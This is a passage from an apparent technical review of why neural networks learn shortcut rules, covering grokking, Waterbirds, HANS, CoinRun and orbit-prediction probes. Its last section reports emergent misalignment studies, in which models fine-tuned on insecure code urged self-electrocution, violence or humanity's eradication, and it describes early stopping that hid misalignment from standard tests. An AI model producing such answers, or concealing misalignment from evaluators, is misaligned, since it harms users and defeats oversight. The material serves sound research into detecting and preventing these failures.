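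Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can sometimes protect a network from learning details of its training environments. This upper limit exists only if the intended rule leaves some error that those details can remove. In the second table above, the intended rule makes no errors, so a longer rule can never overtake it.

### The coloured digits

To test the account, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell pictures of handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. The networks were meant to use the digit's shape, but each digit was also red or green, and some pictures had a watermark, a pattern of 32 binary pixels along the right edge. In one group of pictures, digits below 5 were green and the rest were red, and in the other group the colours were reversed.

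In the first test, which concerned the lower limit, shape always gave the correct label and there were no informative watermarks. Three quarters of the pictures came from one group, so colour alone was right 75% of the time. In the second test, which concerned the upper limit, the groups were equal in size, so colour was useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape alone could be right at most 85% of the time. Each group had its own set of 50 watermarks. Because the colours followed the flipped labels, a network that memorised all 100 watermarks could identify a picture's group and then use the colour to label it without error.

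To predict the switching points, the researchers had to measure each rule's length in bits. They shuffled every feature but one, so that a network could learn only from that one, and trained it on a few examples. They counted the bits needed to encode the next block of labels using the network's predictions, trained a new network with that block included, and repeated this with larger and larger sets. The rule's length was the total number of bits minus the number needed to encode the same labels with the final network. By this measure, a rule is short if the network learns it from few examples.

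They then trained new networks on the full pictures, using training sets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature across the test pictures and measured how much accuracy fell. In the first test, networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was larger. In the second, networks relied on shape most at intermediate sizes, then on the watermarks as the training set grew further.

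Changing the task moved the switching points in the predicted directions. When colour matched the label less reliably, networks stopped relying on it after fewer examples. When there were more watermarks to memorise, networks relied on shape for longer. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976.

The agreement is only approximate because the theory predicts a complete switch from one feature to another at $N^*$, whereas the networks shifted gradually and used both features near that point. The calculation compares rules that each use a separate feature, and doesn't allow for mixtures. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because measuring a rule's length requires training a new network for every point on a learning curve.

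The measurement is also somewhat circular, because the lengths come from how fast the same kind of network learns each feature alone. The experiment therefore shows that separate learning curves predict which feature the network uses when both are present. It doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape, which still requires the gradient account from the previous section or something like it.

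### Short sums and long sums

If the training set contains no counterexamples, both rules have the same excess error, so the formula's denominator is zero and more examples of the same kind don't help. An experiment with binary addition comes close to this case. He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, trained a machine to add two binary numbers, starting from the lowest bit. Its controller, a small neural network, moves three counters and can look up what it recorded when a counter last showed a given value. The controller doesn't receive the values themselves. This design is meant to keep the learned rule from depending on the input's length.

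They trained three machines at each maximum length, where the length counts the digits of both numbers and the plus sign. Then each machine added 256 pairs of random 100-bit numbers:

| Longest training sum | 100-bit sums exactly right | Symbols right on inputs of 41–500 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 10 symbols | none | 72–83% |
| 20 symbols | 99.2–100% | 97.5–99.1% |
| 40 symbols | 70.7–100% | 98.9–99.8% |

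The machines trained on inputs of up to ten symbols added correctly at those lengths. On 100-bit numbers, their error rate was between 4% and 11% for the lowest four bits, but rose to between 37% and 49% past the twentieth bit, which is close to guessing. He and Wu compare what the machines had learned to "quus", Kripke's rule that matches addition only on small numbers.

A shortage of short sums can't be the reason. By a rough count, there are 7,000 different sums of ten symbols or fewer, and each run drew at least 384,000 training examples, so the machines must have seen nearly all of them. By He and Wu's analysis, sums of up to nine symbols are enough to take the correct procedure through every situation it can meet, including every kind of carry. Another rule still fitted these short sums, which He and Wu put down to spare states in the controller. Sums of up to twenty symbols exposed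 most of that rule's errors.

Training on longer sums didn't improve every result. The 70.7% result came from a machine trained on up to forty symbols. It already made a few mistakes at its training lengths and kept making them on longer inputs, mostly in the highest bits and the mark that ends the answer. Each answer has about 100 bits, so even a small error rate per bit makes many sums wrong.

These figures don't describe ordinary networks. He and Wu also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes its input one step at a time, but none learned addition, even on problems of the lengths used in training.

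### Grokking

The switching formula compares rules after training has finished. It doesn't give the number of training steps a network needs to switch rules, which can be large. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks learning modular arithmetic fitted their training examples early but became accurate on new ones only much later in training. They called this *grokking*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, reserves the word for runs with a long delay, since many networks make small improvements late in training.

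In modular arithmetic, numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. In division modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. A network can memorise the answers in its training set as a table, or learn a method that works for every pair of numbers. Nanda and colleagues analysed trained networks in 2023 and found such a method, built from sine and cosine waves. Barak and colleagues had found, with a related task, that learning can advance steadily while the loss and the error rate stay flat. The jump in test accuracy can therefore come at the end of a gradual process.

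A common explanation involves *weight decay*, a penalty that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. As *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) summarises it, weights that memorise and weights that generalise both fit the training data, but those that generalise are smaller. Once the network has memorised the table, its errors no longer change the weights, and weight decay gradually moves it towards the general method. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* connects this to description length. It estimates a network's complexity from how far the network can be compressed, and finds that complexity rises while the network memorises and falls as it generalises.

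That leaves open why some networks grok and others generalise straight away. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat it as a race between memorising and generalising. They trained small transformers on half of the division problems for a given prime number. For the prime 113, that is 6,328 problems, and a table of the answers takes about 43,000 bits. They timed memorising alone by giving networks an equally long list of random answers, which no general method can produce. They timed generalising by counting the passes through the real problems before a network reached 99% accuracy on the half it had not been trained on.

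Small networks generalised before they could have memorised the table, and showed no delay, even when they had room to store it. Larger networks memorised faster, and grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising, though with a consistent offset. The time to memorise depended almost entirely on how much of a network's storage capacity the table filled. Song and Ye's fitted formula gives about 37 passes to memorise a table that fills 10% of the capacity, and about 3,100 for one that fills 50%. The comparison is imperfect because a network may also memorise some answers while it learns the general method, so the time to generalise isn't a pure measurement.

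Larger primes give longer tables of problems. Song and Ye predicted from their results up to the prime 139 that networks of any size would fail to grok consistently on primes above about 168. They then tested 197 and 199, and at every size they tried, at least one of the ten runs generalised without a delay.

More data also makes grokking happen sooner when it does occur. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained simpler networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. Doubling the data cut the time to generalization by a factor of about four, while doubling the network's width cut it by a factor of only about 1.2. The fitted formula accounts for 73% of the variation, so it is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting a single run.

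### When an unbalanced training set helps

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports a task on which some networks did worse when the training data were balanced so that a shortcut was right no more often than chance, even though balancing supplies more counterexamples to the shortcut. Each input was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The intended rule was whether their sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. The researchers varied the share of the 16,384 training examples on which the rule and the shortcut agreed, and trained small transformers with one or two layers. Each layer had one or two *attention heads*, the components that select which parts of the input to combine.

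They ran each combination 30 times with different random starting weights. A run counted as a success if, at any check during training, the network got all 2,048 test counterexamples right.

| Network | Shortcut right in 50% of training data | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% succeeded | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
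| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang call their explanation *shortcut saturation*. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the network learns it quickly, and the examples that fit it soon contribute less to the gradient, as in gradient starvation. The counterexamples still have a large loss, so they dominate the gradient. In the two-layer, two-head networks, the counterexamples' combined contribution at the end of training was on average about 17 times as large as that of all the other examples, although there were only one-ninth as many of them. With balanced data, the two groups contributed about equally, and the networks never learned the shortcut strongly.

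The counterexamples also produced large gradients in one-layer networks, but these networks kept using the shortcut. Chou and Hoang suggest that the two rules compete for the same weights in a single layer, whereas a network with a second layer can learn the intended rule there. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they didn't intervene on the gradients to test whether larger ones cause networks to switch rules.

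The description-length account doesn't easily explain this result. With balanced data, the shortcut doesn't help predict the labels, so a network that hasn't learned the intended rule has to store 16,384 labels at one bit each. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, correcting its errors takes only about 7,700 bits. Learning the intended rule therefore saves more bits with balanced data, yet the two-layer networks learned it less often. The formula assumes that training can find the rule that needs the fewest bits, but on this task, whether training found it depended on what the network had learned first.

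It is unclear how far the effect extends. When the numbers ranged from 0 to 10, which made the task easier, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in all ten runs, even on balanced data. In a version with three possible labels and the largest number as the shortcut, one-layer networks did better than two-layer ones. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached a perfect score when the shortcut was right 90% of the time, but 15 of those 21 later returned to a rule close to the shortcut.

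## Accurate predictions from a false rule

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass an ordinary test, because the test examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples and include just as few counterexamples. Three experiments published between 2019 and 2021, using photographs, sentences and a video game, measured how far a model with a good score could depart from the intended rule.

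### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 pictures showed a waterbird on land.

The researchers took a standard image network already trained on other photographs and trained it on these pictures until it classified every one correctly, including the counterexamples. They then divided the test pictures into four groups by bird and background. Average accuracy was 97.3% with the groups weighted as in the training set, but accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%. Errors in the rare groups barely lower the average. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so misclassifying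 40% of them would lower average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The network seems to have kept the shortcut and memorised the counterexamples in its training set. The shortcut was even stronger early in training. After one pass through the training data, average accuracy was 93.8%, but accuracy in the worst group was 6.7%. This fits Fazla and Hashemi's finding that such a network learns the background first.

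Sagawa and colleagues also tried a training method that lowers the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. By itself, it raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. Once a network fits every training picture, every group's loss is already low, so they combined the method with limits on memorising. Stopping after one pass through the training data gave 86.0%, and a strong penalty on large weights gave 84.6%. The same penalty with ordinary training gave only 21.3%, because the network then fitted the common groups by making more errors on the rare ones. The method also needs every training picture's background to be labelled, so somebody has to suspect the shortcut before training.

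### Sentences that share their words

In *natural language inference*, a model receives two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

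MNLI, a standard training collection, has 392,702 sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that supported the shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contained a negation. A model could get those 133 right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

The researchers wrote a test, HANS, with 30,000 pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The shortcut of answering "entailment" for such pairs is right for half of them. The researchers tested four models, including BERT, which was then one of the best language models and scored about 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, all four answered "entailment" almost every time. On the pairs where that was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the second sentence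 swapped the subject and object of the first.

People also found HANS hard. Ninety-five online workers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so the shortcut probably didn't cause their mistakes. Other tests had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so its mistakes didn't come from a lack of grammatical information. Training on MNLI had done little to make it use that information here.

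When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. BERT also improved on word-overlap sentences from another dataset, with different vocabulary and grammar. But a model can learn a new false rule from the added pairs. In one version, the pairs included passive sentences that didn't entail the second sentence, but none that did. BERT then got 0% on the missing kind, probably because it had learned that a passive sentence never entails the second sentence.

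### The coin at the end of the level

In *reinforcement learning*, a network called an *agent* chooses actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player crosses a level full of enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

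They called this *goal misgeneralisation*: in a new environment, an agent acts as capably as before but gets little reward, because its behaviour fits a different goal from the intended one. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One averages over possible goals $R$, weighted by a prior $\eta$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

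The other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, averages over policies (ways of choosing actions) that don't aim at any goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. An agent that got stuck would also receive low reward, but its path would not look like the pursuit of a goal.

The definition doesn't determine which false goal the agent has learned. Running to the end fits "move right", but it also fits "go to the tall wall", and the researchers needed more experiments to favour the first. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which didn't show whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

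Later tests show that a score on CoinRun is easy to mistake for partial success, because an agent on its way to the end of a level can pick up the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59% of levels where the coin had been moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then collected coins wherever they were placed.

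### Equal scores, different rules

The CoinRun agents behaved much the same whichever random weights they started from, but this isn't true of all models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training source. If engineers look only at that score, they get an arbitrary one of these models.

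When its weights started at zero and it was trained without counterexamples, the two-feature model from earlier relied mostly on the spurious feature. If the intended feature's weight starts at 0.8 instead, the same training on the same data ends with contributions of 0.82 from the intended feature and 0.18 from the spurious one. Both models reach zero loss, and no test set without counterexamples could distinguish them. On a counterexample, the second model's output is 0.64 times the correct label, so it gets every counterexample right, while the first model gets every one wrong.

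D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a *structural* failure, in which the false rule predicts better on the training data. Their example is a network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which could draw on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate rule for that dataset had to use them. Networks trained on such data should all share the fault. With underspecification, a rule without the fault can score just as well, and some networks may learn it while others don't.

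To see which was happening, D'Amour and colleagues trained models several times, changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. They then ran *stress tests*, which measure behaviour that ordinary tests don't cover. One kind breaks the results down by group, as Sagawa and colleagues did with the birds. Another uses data from a different source or of a different kind, and a third changes one thing about an input to see whether the answer changes. Models with equal scores on ordinary tests performed differently on the stress tests in every area the researchers studied, including medical images, language and patient records. The result of a stress test on one trained network may therefore not hold for another, even one trained with the same data and code.

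Rewarding correct answers doesn't solve the problem either. Chang and Geng (2026) point out in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* that a language model earns the same reward for mistaking a correlation for a cause as for reasoning correctly, as long as it reaches the right answer.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A stress test for a shortcut works only if somebody has thought of the shortcut. Vafa and colleagues started from the other end: they chose an intended rule and tested whether a network used it when learning something new. Their main example was planetary motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which predicts their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies,

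$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses leave open, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They recorded the planets' positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own *token*, the separate item that a transformer takes as input. The resulting dataset contained 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position.

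The model predicted planets' positions very accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that the planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues developed the *inductive bias probe* to find out what rule produced these predictions. The probe uses the idea of a *state*, which is everything about a situation that affects what happens next. For a planet and its sun under Newton's laws, the state consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. A network that has learned the intended rule should treat two situations with the same state alike, and should be able to treat situations with different states differently.

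The simplest version uses a walker on a line of five squares who starts at the left end and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" lead to the same state because both end on the second square, while "right, right" ends on the third. The researchers first train a network to predict legal moves. Then they label each square 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences and record its answers on other sequences. They repeat this with 100 random labellings.

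Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the network's answer for sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the state that $x$ leads to. The first measure is how often two sequences with the same state get the same answer:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\left(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\right)$$

The second is how often two sequences with different states get different answers:

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\left(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\right)$$

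Both are necessary, because a network that always answered 0 would do perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. They also ran the probe on the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces and different orders of moves can lead to the same board. An LSTM and a transformer gave these results:

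| Task and network | Top prediction was a legal move | Same state, same answer | Different state, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, LSTM | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Line, transformer | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, LSTM | 99.6% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Othello, transformer | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The transformer was at least as good as the LSTM at predicting legal moves in both tasks, but it did much worse on the probe for the line. In Othello, both networks were more likely to confuse two boards that allowed the same next moves. It seems they had learned enough about the board to list the legal moves, which was all their training required. Learning to predict moves still helped when Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to judge which colour had more pieces. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from random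 weights.

Planetary states vary continuously, so exact matches are too rare to count, and the researchers used a more general version of the probe for orbits. They again fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets, but the labels were now simple functions of the Newtonian state. They then compared the network's answers with those of a model that received the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

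### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict force. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

A larger test used 10,000 simulated systems and only the size of the force. The training data included two labelled points from each test system, which is enough to fix the product of the masses, so only the distance still varied. The researchers applied *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of the network's predictions. Each sample covered many solar systems, and each produced a different law:

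| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. As a check, the researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple model that received the true state and copied from the most similar cases. The search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the method could recover the law when the predictions followed it.

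Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The five formulas show that the network's force predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but not that it had five laws of its own. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and it would also return a different one each time for a network with large, irregular errors.

### Why the network missed the law

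In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued that particular design choices had caused the failure. The first choice they examined was the use of 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin's token with its own list of numbers, which starts out random. The lists for neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike at first than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

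Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released. They looked for a direction in the tokens' numbers that matched the true coordinate, and the best one accounted for about 86% of the variation. On the resulting map, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Newton's law requires the distance to the sun, which is hard to work out from such a map. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network could have stored a better map in a form this method can't detect.

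They studied the effect of the bins further on a simpler task, predicting points on a wave. With $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens, the share of variation missing from the map was roughly

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

so twice as many bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the benefit of extra data shrank as the dataset grew, whereas cutting the number of bins to 128 improved the map dramatically.

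Continuous coordinates avoid the problem because they represent nearby positions as nearby numbers from the start. Vafa and colleagues had found that they worked less well than bins, which Liu and colleagues traced to accumulating errors. The network predicts each new position from its own earlier predictions, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates outperformed bins at every data size they tried.

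Even so, the network didn't use Newton's approach. Given the last 100 positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. Measurements like the ellipse's length and width could be read from its internal activity with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model, meaning one that fits a curve to past positions and continues it.

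They then cut the network's *context*, the number of past positions it could use, from 100 to two. Under Newton's laws, two positions are enough to find the next one if the time step $\Delta t$ is short:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the acceleration $\mathbf{a}$ due to gravity. With this short context, the results reversed. The $R^2$ was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

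The Keplerian network predicted more accurately over long stretches because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. An engineer who chose between the two networks by prediction error would therefore have rejected the one that represented the force more precisely. The ellipse is correct for these data, since every orbit is one, but it would be a false rule in a system where, for example, two large planets pull on each other. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations of this kind, but they didn't test this.

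### What the two papers leave open

The papers show that the same kind of network can represent orbits in different ways, depending on how engineers encode positions and how much of the past they provide. They also show that more data of the same kind may not make up for a poor encoding. But limiting the context to two positions gives the network a strong hint. Liu and colleagues chose that length because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two positions, and a scientist looking for an unknown law wouldn't know what length to choose. A later section covers other ways to build such knowledge into a network.

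The reply also measures something different from the original experiment. Vafa and colleagues used an inductive bias probe, which tests what a network does when it has to learn a new task from a few examples. Liu and colleagues didn't rerun that probe on their improved networks. They tested whether the force could be read from a network's internal activity, but being able to read it there doesn't prove that the network uses it. Their simulations were also simpler, with one planet per system and a sun of the same strength every time, so their networks never had to learn how force depends on mass.

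Neither paper settles whether large general models recognise when Newton's law applies, though their training data includes textbooks that state it. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025. They gave each model 450 positions from a simulated solar system and the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten values were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. The masses are fixed within one system, so anyone who recognises the inverse-square law needs only one value to calculate the others. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to recover Newton's law.

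That test covered five solar systems. The researchers couldn't fine-tune the models, as the full probe requires, because the models' owners don't release the weights. The test also checked only whether the models would recognise the law unprompted. A model that fails might still apply the law correctly when a question mentions gravity.

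## Overgeneralisation after fine-tuning on narrow examples

Most of the networks described so far learned a single task from random starting weights. Engineers often teach a language model a specialised task by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The model has already trained on an enormous amount of text, and usually on examples of helpful and harmless answers, so its inductive bias during fine-tuning comes largely from that earlier training.

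Suppose engineers fine-tune a model on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contains a security hole the answer doesn't mention. The rules "write insecure code when asked for code" and "give people harmful answers" both fit every example. They differ only on other requests, such as a question about what to do when bored. If the engineers wanted the model to learn only the narrow rule, the broad rule is false, and a model that adopts it has overgeneralised.

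Marty and colleagues' account of description length suggests why a model might learn the broad rule instead of the narrow one. For a model that is already trained, the relevant length is presumably that of the change to its behaviour, and the narrow rule is longer because it needs an extra condition confining the change to code. Training on more insecure code does little to favour the narrow rule, since the code contains no counterexamples to the broad one. This is only an analogy, because Marty and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. Soligo and colleagues, cited in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), provide some direct evidence. They found that training reaches the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one, judged by efficiency and stability.

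### Insecure code and harmful advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on insecure code and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*. An answer counts as misaligned if it is, for example, harmful, deceptive or hostile to people. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that both the question and the harmful content must lie outside the fine-tuning subject, and that the change must not simply reflect a loss of ability.

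The model still answered most questions normally. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

In one control condition, the fine-tuning examples contained secure code, and the broad misalignment didn't appear. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated this comparison on the eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.2% after fine-tuning on secure code. Fine-tuning on code is therefore not enough to cause the effect.

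In the other control, the code was still insecure, but the requests gave an educational reason for it. This largely prevented broad misalignment, although *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the models still wrote insecure code about as often as before. Giving insecure code to someone who wants it for a class isn't harmful, so these examples no longer fit the rule "give people harmful answers".

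The second control worked less well than it first seemed. Some of the misalignment came back when a prompt included the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that models trained on code written by Claude gave 0.6% misaligned answers in the standard test but 7.3% when the prompt evoked the educational setting. Models trained on code written by GPT-4.1 stayed near zero in both tests, so the outcome also depends on features of the data that are not part of either rule.

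### Twelve open models

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the effect is. They took 12 downloadable models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights and fine-tuned separate copies of each on secure and insecure code, nearly always with two random seeds. The models then completed 240 sentences, three times each, and another language model scored every completion from 0 to 10. One sentence began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after fine-tuning on secure code, but after fine-tuning on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them. The study covered more than a million responses, including those from models tested partway through training.

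Only two models scored significantly worse after fine-tuning on insecure code with both seeds, and three more did so with one seed. The table gives each model's score after fine-tuning on secure code minus its score after fine-tuning on insecure code. The last column gives the share of the coding task the model had learned at the last checkpoint (a copy saved during training) before a significant gap appeared.

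| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap with each seed | Task already learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 and 4.42 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 and 1.21 | 97% and 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) and 2.29 | 98% (second seed) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) and 2.06 | 87% (second seed) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) and 1.00 | 100% (second seed) |

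In the seven runs with a significant gap, the models usually learned the narrow task first and became broadly misaligned later. Stopping training at the last safe checkpoint preserved 93% of task performance on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. OpenAI doesn't release checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate instead. That removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance.

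"Safe" here means only that the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers also gave the early-stopped models prompts that told them to be malicious or evil, or that mentioned insecure code. Early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the 52–53% after full training and well above the 21–27% after training on secure code. Stopping early seems to have hidden some of its misalignment. The result for DeepSeek-V3.1 was better. When told to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% after training on secure code and 74% after full training.

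Early stopping also failed when the fine-tuning data consisted of reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned before reaching 90% of their training progress, on average after 39%. Part of the difference from the code results may come from how Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress. For code, they measured how insecure the model's code had become, but for medical advice they used the training loss, which can keep falling after a model has mastered a task. The medical data are also closer to the test, because bad advice about patients' safety resembles the harm that many of the test sentences are about.

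### Does size matter?

Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, the gap after fine-tuning on insecure code grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.67. After fine-tuning on medical data, the correlation was 0.90. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the 0.67 correlation depends on the models with about 200 billion weights or more, and that differences between model families could explain it.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size in eight open models of 4 to 70 billion weights, which they fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, before and after fine-tuning. If a behaviour's rate went from $r$ to $r'$, its shift was

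$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

which is the share of the remaining room for misalignment that fine-tuning used up. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5. The average shift was 0.57 for a model of 14 billion weights, 0.31 for one of 70 billion and 0.00 for one of 27 billion. The 14-billion model also lost ability on ordinary tests, which may account for part of its score.

These results don't contradict a threshold near 200 billion weights for insecure code, because none of the eight models was that large. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models' average misalignment rate on the original eight questions was 0.00, much as Schreiber and Goldstein's results for smaller models would suggest. But the fine-tuning shifted discrimination by 0.18, so the eight questions can fail to detect a change. Domingues and colleagues also used only one seed per combination, and the verdicts for three of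 Schreiber and Goldstein's models varied with the seed.

### Predicting which questions go wrong

Fine-tuning affects some questions far more than others. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which ones from a model's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes a question, recorded before fine-tuning on the narrow data. They compared the activations $a_i$ for each question $i$ with 150 random directions $d_j$ and calculated

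$$v_{ij} = (a_i^{\top} d_j)^2$$

which measures how strongly the question's activations point along each direction. A regression on these numbers accounted for between 22% and 52% of the variation in how harmless the answers were after fine-tuning. The researchers tested this on two models of 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code. The prediction concerns differences between questions and doesn't show whether a given model will become misaligned at all.

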